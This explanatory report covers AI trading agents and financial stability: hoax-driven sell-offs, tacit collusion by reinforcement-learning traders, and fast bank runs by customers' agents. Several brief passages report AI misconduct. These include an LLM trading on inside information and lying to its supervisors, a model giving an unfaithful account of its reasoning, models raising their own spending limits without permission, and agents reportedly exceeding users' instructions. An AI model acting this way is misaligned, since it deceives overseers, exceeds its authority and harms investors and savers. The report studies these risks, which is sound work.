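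These are research prototypes, and none of the released programs can send an order to a broker. US rules also require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. But those limits would do little to stop agents from selling in response to a false report, because an agent needs no credit to sell shares its owner already holds.

The researchers then gave three LLMs a position of 300 shares and a series of false reports, including four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

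| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna sold | DeepSeek V4 Flash sold | Gemini 3.5 Flash sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented accounting investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold, they usually sold everything. Luna mostly kept its shares after the AP and Pentagon reports and replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the AP tweet referred to "the President", but in only 28% when it named Barack Obama, as the original did. With the name included, Gemini usually recognised the hack or called the message a hoax. A model's success against a famous hoax is therefore poor evidence that it would detect a new one.

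Finally, Wang and Saxena put simulated agents into a market for a share worth $100. The agents sold as often as the LLMs had. Each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, roughly the time a popular open-source trading agent takes. Without agents, the invented investigation lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on DeepSeek's answers, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. This happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 300.

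The speed of the selling mattered more than the number of shares. When a single program sold 120,000 shares, worth $12 million, over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. When 400 agents sold their entire combined holdings, also 120,000 shares, within about four minutes, the price fell by about 9.6%. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual shares did not start in any of the 300 runs that included it, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average was falling too.

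Simple rules outside the model worked better. Freezing the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall reduced the drop from 9.6% to 1.1%. Requiring a second source stopped the agents from reacting to the fake headline, but it did not help when other people's selling had started the fall. In that case, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened a 9.2% crash to 17.3%. A common safeguard, selling automatically after a 3% loss, made matters much worse. It left the price down by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit. A limit that only stopped the agent from trading did not have this effect.

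The simulation's setup made a crash more likely. The market was about as deep as that for a thinly traded share, every agent owned the share being traded, and all of them worked on the same four-minute cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%. The three LLMs were not the strongest available in late 2026. Prices recovered within minutes because the simulation included investors who kept buying below $100 and because no lender asked anyone for cash. The experiment is good evidence that one false report can cause a flash crash in a single share, but it doesn't test whether banks or leveraged funds would get into trouble.

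### When the AI trader is the manipulator

A reinforcement-learning trader's orders affect what other traders see and do. If misleading orders raise its profit, training will reinforce them just as it would reinforce a good forecast, because the training score counts profit regardless of its source. In Mizuta's *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020), a program searching for the most profitable strategy in an artificial market arrived at manipulation, although nobody had programmed it to manipulate.

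An LLM agent can break a rule it has read and understood. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment in which researchers told an LLM to obey securities law and maximise profit, then gave it private information. The model traded on the information and lied about it to its supervisors. Insider trading is a different offence from manipulation, but an agent that could profit from manipulation would face the same conflict between profit and a rule.

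Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in *AI and Central Banking* (2025) that profit-seeking trading algorithms might manipulate markets, collude, or cause volatility and even systemic risk. The evidence for this still comes mainly from simulations and controlled tests.

### How trading programs learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) gives the most detailed account of collusion between AI traders. In its simulated market, two speculators know what an asset will soon be worth. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. A market maker, a dealer who stands ready to trade with everyone, sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets the price.

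A small example without noise traders shows why two speculators would like to limit their buying. Suppose the usual price is 100, the asset will be worth 110, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 units, the price rises to 106.7 and each earns 11.1. If each buys only 2.5 units, the price rises to 105 and each earns 12.5. But if one buys 3.75 units while the other buys 2.5, the first earns 14.1 and the other's profit drops to 9.4. Both therefore gain from buying less only if something stops each of them from buying more to earn that extra profit.

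Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the previous price, the asset's previous value and its current value. The program usually picks the order size with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random. After each trade it updates one entry in the table:

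new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation).

Here *α*, set at 0.01 in the main experiments, is the weight on the latest result, and *ρ*, set at 0.95, is the value of future profit relative to current profit. The programs cannot communicate, and their instructions do not mention cooperation.

When the market has little noise and many investors who ignore news about the asset's value, the programs learn to punish each other. Each trades cautiously as long as the last price was close to what joint restraint would produce. If the price strays too far, both trade aggressively for about two rounds and earn less. When the researchers added an unexpected order to the market, the programs ignored small disturbances and reacted about equally strongly to all larger ones, which is consistent with a threshold. In this setting, the programs earned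 about 10% more than competing speculators would have, roughly three quarters of the gain that a perfect cartel could achieve. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' tables.

When there is a lot of noise, a program cannot infer from the price what its rival did, so threats of retaliation do not work. The programs still earn more than they would under competition, because the way they learn is biased against large orders. The profit on a large order depends heavily on luck. If the order loses money, the program lowers its estimate for that size and stops choosing it, so the estimate stays too low. If the order does well, the program chooses that size again, and further results correct the estimate. Over time, the programs stop placing large orders even when these would be profitable. Both end up trading cautiously, and each benefits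 from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative. In the example, the speculators' restraint leaves the price of an asset worth 110 at 105 instead of 106.7. Dou and colleagues also find that the market becomes less liquid. When punishment sustains the restraint, the speculators' extra profit comes from investors who ignore news, and when bad learning sustains it, from noise traders. Having more speculators weakens both kinds of collusion.

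These programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, far more than a real market would allow, and the rules of their market never changed. Both also used the same algorithm with the same settings. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then face rivals that had learned elsewhere. However, the researchers found that identical settings make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it. When the programs could choose how sophisticated their own learning should be, they tended to settle on less advanced versions, because an upgrade by one would push the other to upgrade and wipe out both programs' profits.

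### Overcharging without collusion

Similar results can arise where traders cannot punish each other. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2025; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2026), Colliard, Foucault and Lovo had two Q-learning market makers compete to sell a share to each of a million customers in turn, in a game designed to leave no room for tacit collusion. The programs still settled on prices well above the competitive level, sometimes almost twice as high, according to HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026).

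The programs failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. A slightly lower price wins more customers on average, but on any single try the customer may not buy, or the share may turn out to be worth more than the price. When prices are high, the gain from undercutting is large enough for the programs to detect despite this noise. As prices fall, the gain shrinks, and the programs stop experimenting before they detect it. Adding more market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level.

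This supports Dou and colleagues' account of bad learning, since noise made the programs less competitive in both studies. It also means that high profits alone don't establish collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for simulated power markets, where some high profits pointed to tacit collusion and others did not. A regulator who sees AI traders earning too much would have to find out whether they react to each other before calling it collusion. The remedy also depends on the cause, because hiding past prices removed the extra profit in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market but would not teach a market maker to undercut.

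Colliard and colleagues found that when the asset became more volatile, the market makers' profits fell and they soon switched to higher prices. When it became less volatile, their profits rose at the price they were already charging, so they kept it. If real market makers learned in this way, trading would become more expensive in turbulent markets and stay expensive afterwards.

Evidence on LLM agents is more varied. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that GPT-4 agents pricing products quickly set prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in prompt wording moved those prices up or down. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that LLM sellers in the kind of auction stock exchanges use colluded much more when they could message each other, less under regulatory oversight, and more under pressure from an authority figure. *Competitive Market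 Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that LLM traders reach competitive prices less reliably than people do and that models differ widely, so some of their odd prices may result from poor trading rather than collusion.

### When manipulation becomes systemic

Most manipulators want money, so they need a working market. Someone who sells borrowed shares and then spreads a false story has to buy the shares back to collect the profit, and may be unable to if a panic closes the market. The man behind the Emulex hoax had bet against the company's shares. His fake press release cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, but he made only about $240,000 and went to prison. The shares recovered most of their loss the same day.

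A scheme like this meets two of the five conditions for a crisis. Agents may respond alike, as the table of hoaxes suggests, and in Wang and Saxena's simulation they traded before the exchange's trading pause could stop them. It is harder to judge whether enough money would be involved. If all 150,000 Robinhood customers with connected agents held $30,000 each in the same asset, as in the simulation, they would own $4.5 billion of it, slightly more than the order that set off the 2010 flash crash, but such concentration is very unlikely. The losses would usually fall on people who own the shares outright, not on leveraged institutions. A profit-seeker could still accidentally start a crisis by targeting a bank or by setting off far more selling than intended when hedge funds are heavily in debt.

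A hostile state may want the disruption itself and does not need to make a profit. It could wait for a week when lenders are already nervous, target banks or the government bonds that leveraged funds hold, and release several false reports at once. Leveraged institutions would then take the losses, and official support would struggle to keep up. An ordinary manipulator would meet those conditions only by chance. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could push investors past the point where it makes sense to withdraw their money. They add that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to watch the whole system.

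The argument is theoretical, and a state has reasons to hold back, including its own investments abroad and the risk of retaliation. Agents also still control too little money to carry out such an attack alone, so false reports would have to make people sell too, as they did before AI agents existed. Agents would contribute by selling in the first minutes, before anyone had denied the story.

Collusion is unlikely to start a crisis. Colluding traders take a little from other investors on every trade, and when punishment begins in Dou and colleagues' market, the speculators trade more aggressively on accurate information. Collusion could make a crisis worse by leaving markets less liquid. In the earlier example of forced selling, five funds with the same holdings were enough to start a self-reinforcing spiral. If less competition among traders increased each sale's effect on the price by a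 quarter, four funds would be enough.

### What AI changes about an old offence

Market manipulation is old and illegal, and most cases are too small to threaten the financial system. The Emulex hoax was too small to do so, and many hoaxes aimed at AI agents would be too. AI also helps defend against manipulation, since Luna often declined to trade on unconfirmed news.

But a successful deception can now be larger in scale. A false press release in 2000 had to persuade thousands of people separately, while one today may only have to persuade a few models that trade for thousands of people. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that an old result in economics, that a well-designed market can reach good prices even when individual traders are naive, assumes that the traders' mistakes are independent.

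Manipulation also becomes cheaper. Someone who pushes a price by trading has to risk their own capital. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the false headline worked without that risk because the agents' own orders moved the price. LLMs also make plausible stories easy to write. Firms can use the same models to test their agents against invented stories, but they have to do so before an attacker tries.

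Legal responsibility may be the hardest part. US law defines spoofing in futures markets by the intention to cancel the order, which is difficult to prove when a program learned the behaviour and its owner did not know. European Union rules also cover orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whatever the trader's intention. Competition law usually looks for an agreement, and Dou and colleagues' programs made none. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour, as trading that earns more than competitive profits when any one trader could earn even more for a while by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection is stronger for the noisy market, where each program simply makes a mistake, than for the quiet one, where the programs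 trade with restraint and punish any that stop doing so.

An LLM agent's written reasoning may not reveal what it was doing either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test in which the most collusive model openly stated its cooperative aims but gave an unfaithful account of its reasoning, while the model with the most faithful account still charged more than the competitive price. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that fines and prison deter people but not a program that pursues only its objective, so supervisors have to watch both the firm and its software. Rules that require order limits and emergency stops avoid part of this problem because an inspector can check whether these controls work without proving intent.

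## Bank runs carried out by customers' AI agents

A bank run can happen without a market crash if enough customers move their money, and an AI agent with access to an account can move a customer's money in seconds. Banks already meet one of the five conditions for a crisis, because they are leveraged and prone to runs. There is no known case of a run by AI agents. But several US banks suffered very fast runs in 2023 without help from AI, and in autumn 2026 US banks reported that agents were trying to operate their customers' accounts.

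### Why a sound bank can fail

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) explains how a bank with good loans can fail. In its model, customers deposit money without knowing how soon they will need it. The bank invests the money in a project that pays well if it finishes but returns only the original sum if the bank stops it early.

Diamond later illustrated the model with numbers. A hundred customers deposit 1 each, and the bank invests the money in a project that returns 1 per unit if the bank stops it early and 2 if it finishes. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what is left among those who wait. If only the 25 customers who need their money early withdraw, the bank pays out 32. The remaining 68 grows to 136, and the 75 customers who waited receive 1.81 each.

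If *f* customers withdraw early, each of those who wait receives

2 × (100 − 1.28*f*) / (100 − *f*).

The payout for waiting falls below the 1.28 paid for withdrawing early once 57 customers have withdrawn, and the bank has nothing left by the 79th withdrawal. A patient customer who expects fewer than 57 withdrawals should therefore wait, and one who expects more should withdraw immediately. Either expectation comes true if enough customers share it. The project is equally good either way, but stopping it early destroys the profit that would have paid everyone.

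Diamond and Dybvig offered two remedies. The first is deposit insurance. Insured customers get their money however much others withdraw, so they have no reason to run, and in the model the insurer never has to pay. The second is for the bank to promise to stop paying after the 25th withdrawal, which reassures the remaining customers. The second remedy works only if the bank knows how many customers really need their money, and a real bank does not.

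Researchers disagree about how often sound banks fail this way. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) found that US banks that failed from 1863 onwards had usually been losing money on their loans for some time. Runs were common before deposit insurance, but they mostly hit weak banks. The model is therefore a better guide to how fast a run can develop than to which bank it will hit.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

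Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for US deposit insurance.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Investors told the start-ups they had funded to withdraw their money, and the advice spread through private messages, phone calls and Twitter. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. By Friday morning the bank expected requests for another $100 billion, and regulators closed it before it could pay out that money. The two days' requests came to about 85% of its deposits.

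On Sunday the US authorities closed Signature Bank in New York and guaranteed all deposits there and at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks against the face value of their bonds, so they could raise cash without selling the bonds at a loss. A third bank, First Republic, lost roughly $100 billion of deposits that spring and failed on 1 May.

Earlier runs were much slower. Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion, or 9% of its deposits, over about ten days before it failed in September 2008. But technology explains only part of the difference. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that relied on large deposits from abroad, lost about 30% of its deposits in around ten days in 1984, before online banking existed. Like Silicon Valley Bank, it had a group of large, uninsured depositors who followed the same news.

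Social media's role is harder to measure than the popular account of a "Twitter bank run" suggests. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that banks discussed more on Twitter beforehand lost more of their market value during the run, even after allowing for bond losses and uninsured deposits. However, the paper measured share prices rather than withdrawals. *Hedging Deposit Run Risk Prior to the 2023 Regional Banking Crisis* (2025) summarises research on digital banking, which found that banks with few branches for their size gained deposits between 2016 and 2022 and then lost large amounts in 2023.

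### What an agent changes

Most customers don't read their bank's financial statements, check its interest rate only once every few years, and find it a chore to open an account elsewhere. An AI agent can check the bank's share price, the news and competitors' rates every few minutes at almost no cost.

Inertia determines how much risk a customer will tolerate before moving their money. Suppose a customer has $50,000 above the insured limit and would lose 10% of it, or $5,000, if the bank failed. If moving the money costs $100 in time and trouble, it is worth doing only when the chance of failure is above 2%. If an agent can do it for $1, the threshold drops to 0.02%. A rumour that was previously too weak to justify moving the money could now justify it, even if the customer is no more nervous than before.

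An agent can also request withdrawals at night and at weekends. For now, most large withdrawals in the United States would have to wait, because Fedwire, which carries most large payments, closes in the evening and at weekends. The main effect would be a long queue of requests when the bank opens, as Silicon Valley Bank faced on its last morning. Instant payment networks run all the time and can carry payments of up to $10 million, but banks set much lower limits for most customers.

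Finally, one developer's choices can affect many accounts. Suchitra Nair of the consultancy Deloitte, quoted in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), warned that agents could react to identical signals, making a run faster and more likely. Banks regard small depositors as a safe source of money because each leaves for personal reasons. Suppose a bank has a million customers with $10,000 each, and 30% of them use the same assistant with the same default settings. The assistant then influences $3 billion in deposits, much as a few investors influenced Silicon Valley Bank's customers. Nagaraj and Lee made the same point about firms' agents that share a model.

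### Chasing interest

Agents could drain a bank slowly without any fear of failure, simply by looking for better rates. Suppose a bank has 100 in deposits on which it pays 0.5% a year. If agents move 40 of them into accounts paying 4%, the bank's yearly interest bill rises by

40 × (4% − 0.5%) = 1.4,

from 0.5 to 1.9. The cost is about the same whether the bank raises its own rate to keep the money or lets it go and borrows at 4% to replace it. US banks typically earn a little over 1% of their assets in a year, so this would take away roughly a whole year's profit.

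The sums at stake are large. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates that paying 3% on the $1.6 trillion of zero-interest deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). This is an upper limit, because customers need some of that money for everyday payments and companies often leave balances with a bank in return for its services. In Britain, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority, puts the money in low-interest accounts at £300 billion.

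Savers would benefit from this, and banks could adapt over several years by charging more for loans or services. The danger is greater for a bank that bought long-term assets when interest rates were low. If its loans and bonds yield 3%, it earns a margin of 2.5 a year on deposits of 100 that cost 0.5%. Once agents have moved 40 of those deposits, so that the bank pays 4% on that part of its funding, the margin falls to 1.1. If all 100 cost 4%, the bank loses 1 a year even though no borrower has defaulted. When rates rise, customers who leave their money in low-rate accounts protect such a bank, and agents would remove that protection.

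During 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's non-interest-bearing deposits fell from about $126 billion to $81 billion as customers spent their cash or moved it to accounts that paid more. The run on the bank began only after its income had weakened.

Rate-chasing can also keep a weak bank open. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) tracks daily account balances at a bank close to failure. Uninsured customers left after bad news, but new insured deposits largely replaced their money. An agent that looks only for the highest insured rate would send its owner's savings to such banks. The savings would be safe, but the deposit insurer could lose more if those banks failed.

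### Fleeing a bank

Flight is a reaction to the bank's safety and not to its interest rate, and the main difference is the time available. A bank can pay customers from its cash and from assets it can sell quickly. How long it lasts is

liquid assets ÷ withdrawals per hour or day.

A bank with liquid assets worth 25% of its deposits lasts two and a half days if customers withdraw 10% of the original deposits each day, and two and a half hours if they withdraw 10% each hour. International rules on liquid assets are based on much slower withdrawals. They require large banks to hold enough to survive thirty days of stress, in which companies take out 40% of uninsured deposits that they don't need for daily operations.

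A withdrawal rate of 10% of deposits an hour is extreme but not absurd. On its last day, Silicon Valley Bank expected requests for about 60% of its deposits, or 6% an hour over a ten-hour day. Those requests came from people using ordinary banking software, so agents would not make the worst runs much worse. But they could cause equally fast runs at banks with many small customers, who have so far been slow to withdraw their money.

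Rate-chasing shows up over months as rising interest costs, so a supervisor has time to ask the bank what it plans to do. Flight may give no warning beyond a few hours of unusual transfers. A bank that has already lost its inattentive customers to better rates has less profit to absorb losses, and its remaining customers are more likely to have agents that can move their money again.

### Barr's warning

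Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, described this risk in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. Barr (2026) imagined agents that detect differences in interest rates or signs of instability and move funds without waiting for their owners. This could cause "runs that unfold in minutes", leaving banks and regulators too little time to respond, according to passages quoted in Charles (2026), *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*.

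At 10% a minute, the bank in the example would last two and a half minutes. A run that fast would require most of its customers to have agents with full access to their accounts, and payment systems would have to accept that volume of withdrawals. Barr did not estimate how likely this is. He acknowledged in the same speech that firms do not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

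Barr's more immediate evidence was that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts. The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine, that the customers had consented, or that the actions matched the customers' instructions. Barr did not name the banks or count the cases. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) points out that these findings do not show that any transfer was completed or that any customer had refused permission.

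Other accounts make the problem look more ordinary than the term "rogue agents" suggests. In some cases customers had given agents their user names and passwords, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Morgan Stanley had seen no unauthorised agents, and the chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab said the daily number of blocked agents was small. The claim that some agents had gone beyond their users' instructions came from an October Axios report that relied on unnamed sources.

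In a speech giving his own views, Barr suggested strict authentication, explicit consent for each specific action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. No new regulation accompanied these suggestions.

### How banks have restricted outside agents

By the time Barr spoke, the largest US banks had already acted to limit customers' AI agents. Meta's September launch of a personal assistant called Muse had increased their fear that consumer software would move idle cash on a large scale. Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or making transactions, though some data services may still read account information, Albu reports. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account. JPMorgan is keeping outside agents out while it builds its own tools. Some banks have also rewritten their terms of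 service to ban such agents, according to *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026).

Banks have two reasons for these restrictions, which are difficult to tell apart from outside. Unidentified software in a customer's account is a security problem. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) quotes two industry leaders who say that banks did not build their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer. The restrictions also protect banks' cheap deposits from competition. According to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the restrictions.

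Banks' blocks on AI agents may not last. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, reports that some of the blocking banks are helping to design an official route for Meta's assistant, and expects banks to sell access eventually. Blocks can also miss an agent that uses a customer's password and web browser, because it can look much like the customer. Requiring a person to approve each transfer slows a run more than blocking does, but less than it sounds. If the agent has already opened the new account and filled in the form, the customer only has to tap a button, which might take a minute, whereas the whole process once took a week.

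Restricting agents during a panic could make it worse. Customers may take a sudden ban as a sign that the bank cannot pay and rush to withdraw, much as traders in China rushed to sell in 2016 before trading halted. A bank therefore needs to settle its rules on agents before trouble starts.

#### Consent and liability

The law is unsettled on what counts as permission and who pays for mistakes. In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers. This limit generally does not apply if the consumer gave the person making the transfer the means of access, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A customer who shares a password with an agent can therefore be left with the loss. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo treats an agent's actions as the customer's own, according to Beliūnas.

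That settles the matter between the bank and the customer, at least in theory, but leaves open whether the customer could recover the money from the company that built the agent, and what happens if a hidden instruction on a web page caused the transfer. It is also hard to treat a vague goal such as "keep my savings safe" as consent to a particular overnight transfer.

British proposals go further in separating the customer's identity from the agent's. The Mills Review suggests giving each agent a verifiable identity, so that a firm can tell who is acting, for whom and with what authority. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, customers could give an agent limited authority and later withdraw it, though the UK has no agreed definition of agent identity yet. Such a system would make agents safer to use and therefore more common. Mills acknowledges that if enough people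 delegate their finances to agents, money could move continuously between providers.

Who bears the cost of agents' mistakes indirectly affects financial stability. If customers do, fewer people will let agents manage their accounts. If banks do, they will block agents or limit the transfers they can make. Clear rules that protect customers and give agents access to accounts would be the most convenient for savers, but would also allow the fastest runs.

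### How well the brakes hold

#### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance is the best reason to doubt that ordinary customers' agents would cause a run. It covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank in the United States, £120,000 in the United Kingdom and €100,000 in the European Union. The US deposit insurer found that more than 99% of accounts were below the limit at the end of 2022. An agent that takes insurance into account would have no loss to avoid by moving insured deposits. It could also make the system safer by spreading a rich customer's money across several banks so that insurance covers all of it.

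Even insured customers may briefly lose access to their money when a bank fails. US authorities usually make insured money available by the next working day, but other countries can take longer. An owner who tells an agent to make sure the rent money is always available has given it a reason to leave a troubled bank, and if moving is free, it has little reason to stay. Insurance also does less to protect the banking system than the share of fully insured accounts suggests, because the few accounts above the limit held more than 40% of US deposits by value.

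#### Limits on transfers

Most banks limit how much a retail customer can send in a day, and fraud checks can delay an unusual payment. If each customer can move only 10% of a balance per day, a bank with liquid assets worth 25% of deposits can meet withdrawals for at least two and a half days, however fast the agents are. A transfer limit therefore acts much like a circuit breaker for deposits, giving the bank and the central bank time to respond, though it doesn't reduce the number of customers who want to leave.

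A limit on an agent has to be outside the agent's control, so a bank's own systems are a better place for it than the agent's settings. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets from the company Circle without human permission, but does not describe the test.

#### Emergency lending

A central bank can lend a sound bank the money to pay its customers, taking the bank's loans and bonds as security. This addresses the problem Diamond and Dybvig described, because the bank no longer has to stop good projects early. But the bank has to prepare. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little collateral to the Federal Reserve in advance, had not tested the borrowing process in 2022, and could not transfer enough securities in time the evening before it failed.

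If the bank in the example had already pledged loans against which it could borrow another 45, it could pay out 70% of its deposits. It would last seven hours if customers withdrew 10% of deposits an hour. In 2024 the Group of Thirty, a panel of senior bankers, officials and academics, recommended that banks pledge enough in advance to cover all the debts that customers or lenders could demand back in a run. If banks did so, the speed of agents would matter much less, though borrowing would still not make an insolvent bank solvent.

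#### Well-informed agents

A good agent might read a bank's accounts, find it healthy and ignore a rumour that would frighten a person, which would help in many cases. Correia and colleagues found that simple figures from public accounts predict bank failures well, and an agent can read those accounts for every bank in the country. Silicon Valley Bank had disclosed unrealised losses on its bonds nearly as large as its capital. Agents might have withdrawn money from it gradually during 2022, which could have forced its managers to act earlier or led to a smaller failure.

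The weakness of this argument is that a customer in the Diamond and Dybvig model already knows that the bank's project is good, and decides whether to withdraw based on how many others they expect to do so. An agent that knows other agents can empty the bank within an hour has less reason to wait for better information than a person who expects a slow queue. Simulations suggest that intelligence alone does not solve this problem, since *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) found coordination failures across the leading models it tested.

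The experts in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) put more weight on technical obstacles and customer inertia. An agent removes inertia only for customers who have set one up and trust it with their money. According to the Mills Review, about one in five UK adults is open to letting AI make financial decisions. That is far from a majority, but it would be a large group to share one provider.

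### Companies' cash, money market funds and stablecoins

The factors that slow a run are strongest for household savings and much weaker for other kinds of money, such as money market funds and stablecoins. A money market fund invests in short-term debt and lets investors withdraw on any working day, usually at a fixed price. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer backs with reserves such as government debt and promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar.

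| Where the money is | Insurance | Limits on leaving | Emergency lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household deposits within the insured limit | Full | Low daily limits, and many large US banks block outside agents | Available to the bank |
| Company deposits above the limit | None on the excess | High limits, often with a direct software link to the bank | Available to the bank, if it has pledged assets |
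| Money market funds | None | Payment usually within a day, with compulsory fees for some US funds after heavy withdrawals | No regular access, but special programmes in 2008 and 2020 |
| Stablecoins | None | Trading at any hour, though issuers may redeem only in banking hours | No access for the issuer |

Companies' uninsured cash is the most likely source of a fast run on a bank. A company with $20 million in one account stands to lose far more than a household and already employs people to watch its cash. Many companies have treasury software that can send large payments automatically, so banks' restrictions on consumer assistants do not necessarily affect them. An agent would add the ability to read news about the bank and move money in response. However, a company can't leave the bank entirely if it has loans there or needs the account for its next payroll.

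Money market funds have had runs before. In September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund could no longer repay a full dollar per share because it had lent to Lehman Brothers, and investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds until the US government guaranteed them. Funds that hold only government debt tend to receive money in a panic, and they are an obvious place for an agent seeking higher interest to put a customer's spare cash.

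Stablecoins are the easiest form of money for software to move. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of the reserves behind its token USDC, about 8%, were at the bank. The price of USDC fell below 90 cents that Saturday, when the banks that handle redemptions were closed, and returned to a dollar after the authorities guaranteed the deposits. Agents could deepen such a fall by selling, but they could also limit it by buying the token at 88 cents if they judged correctly that it was worth a dollar.

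*AgentBank* (2026) proposes a bank that runs as a program on a blockchain, has AI agents as customers, and keeps only part of their money in reserve. This recreates the Diamond and Dybvig problem in software. If the program pays everyone in full in the order they ask, those who redeem later bear the losses, so every agent has a reason to redeem early. Blockchain records are public, so all the agents can watch the reserve shrink. The program has no staff who could delay a payment and no central bank backing it. Such systems are currently too small to cause a crisis by themselves, but the risk would grow if banks held their tokens or if the issuers had to sell large amounts of government debt at once.

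Agents' control of money is still the least fulfilled condition for a crisis caused by runs, as it is for trading, because large US banks have closed the main route into household accounts. The institutions at risk are inherently prone to runs, and assistants shared by many customers could easily respond in the same way. The Bank of England noted in November 2026 that UK banks have high levels of liquidity, which would give the authorities more time to act. The outcome would then depend largely on how well they had prepared. In March 2023, US authorities had a weekend, when the payment systems for large sums were closed, to design a guarantee and a new lending programme. The example bank would run out of liquid assets by 12:30 if customers began withdrawing 10% of deposits an hour at 10:00 on a Tuesday morning.

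## What happens when AI agents play depositors and lenders in simulations

There is no known run by AI agents on a real bank, so the closest evidence comes from games. Researchers give agents imaginary money and let them decide whether to withdraw it. In most games, every agent would have done better if none had withdrawn, yet many did. The games are small and artificial, and some of the most striking results depend heavily on how the researchers set them up.

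### Fifteen depositors and one bank

The fullest set of games is FRAIL, which researchers in Shanghai ran in September 2026 and describe in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. In the bank game, fifteen copies of one LLM hold deposits of 15 units in total. In each of twelve rounds, every copy decides whether to withdraw its money, without knowing how many rounds there will be.

The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit if held to the end but only 0.85 if sold early. Depositors who withdraw get 1 per unit, while those who stay get 1.114 at the end if the bank survives, or a share of what the remaining assets fetch if it fails. There is no deposit insurance or central bank lending.

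The bank becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn about 8.48 of the 15 units, so it can lose more than half its deposits and still repay the rest in full. A depositor still in the bank just after that point gets back about 0.84 per unit. An agent that had to choose once and for all would gain 0.114 by staying if the bank survived and lose 0.16 if it failed, so it should stay unless it thinks the bank is more than about 40% likely to fail.

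Each agent sees its own balance, the bank's cash, assets and remaining deposits at the end of the previous round, and the share of deposits withdrawn in that round. The instructions include a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk. The agents cannot communicate. Each one answers with a probability of withdrawing, from 0 to 100, and the software uses that probability to draw the decision at random.

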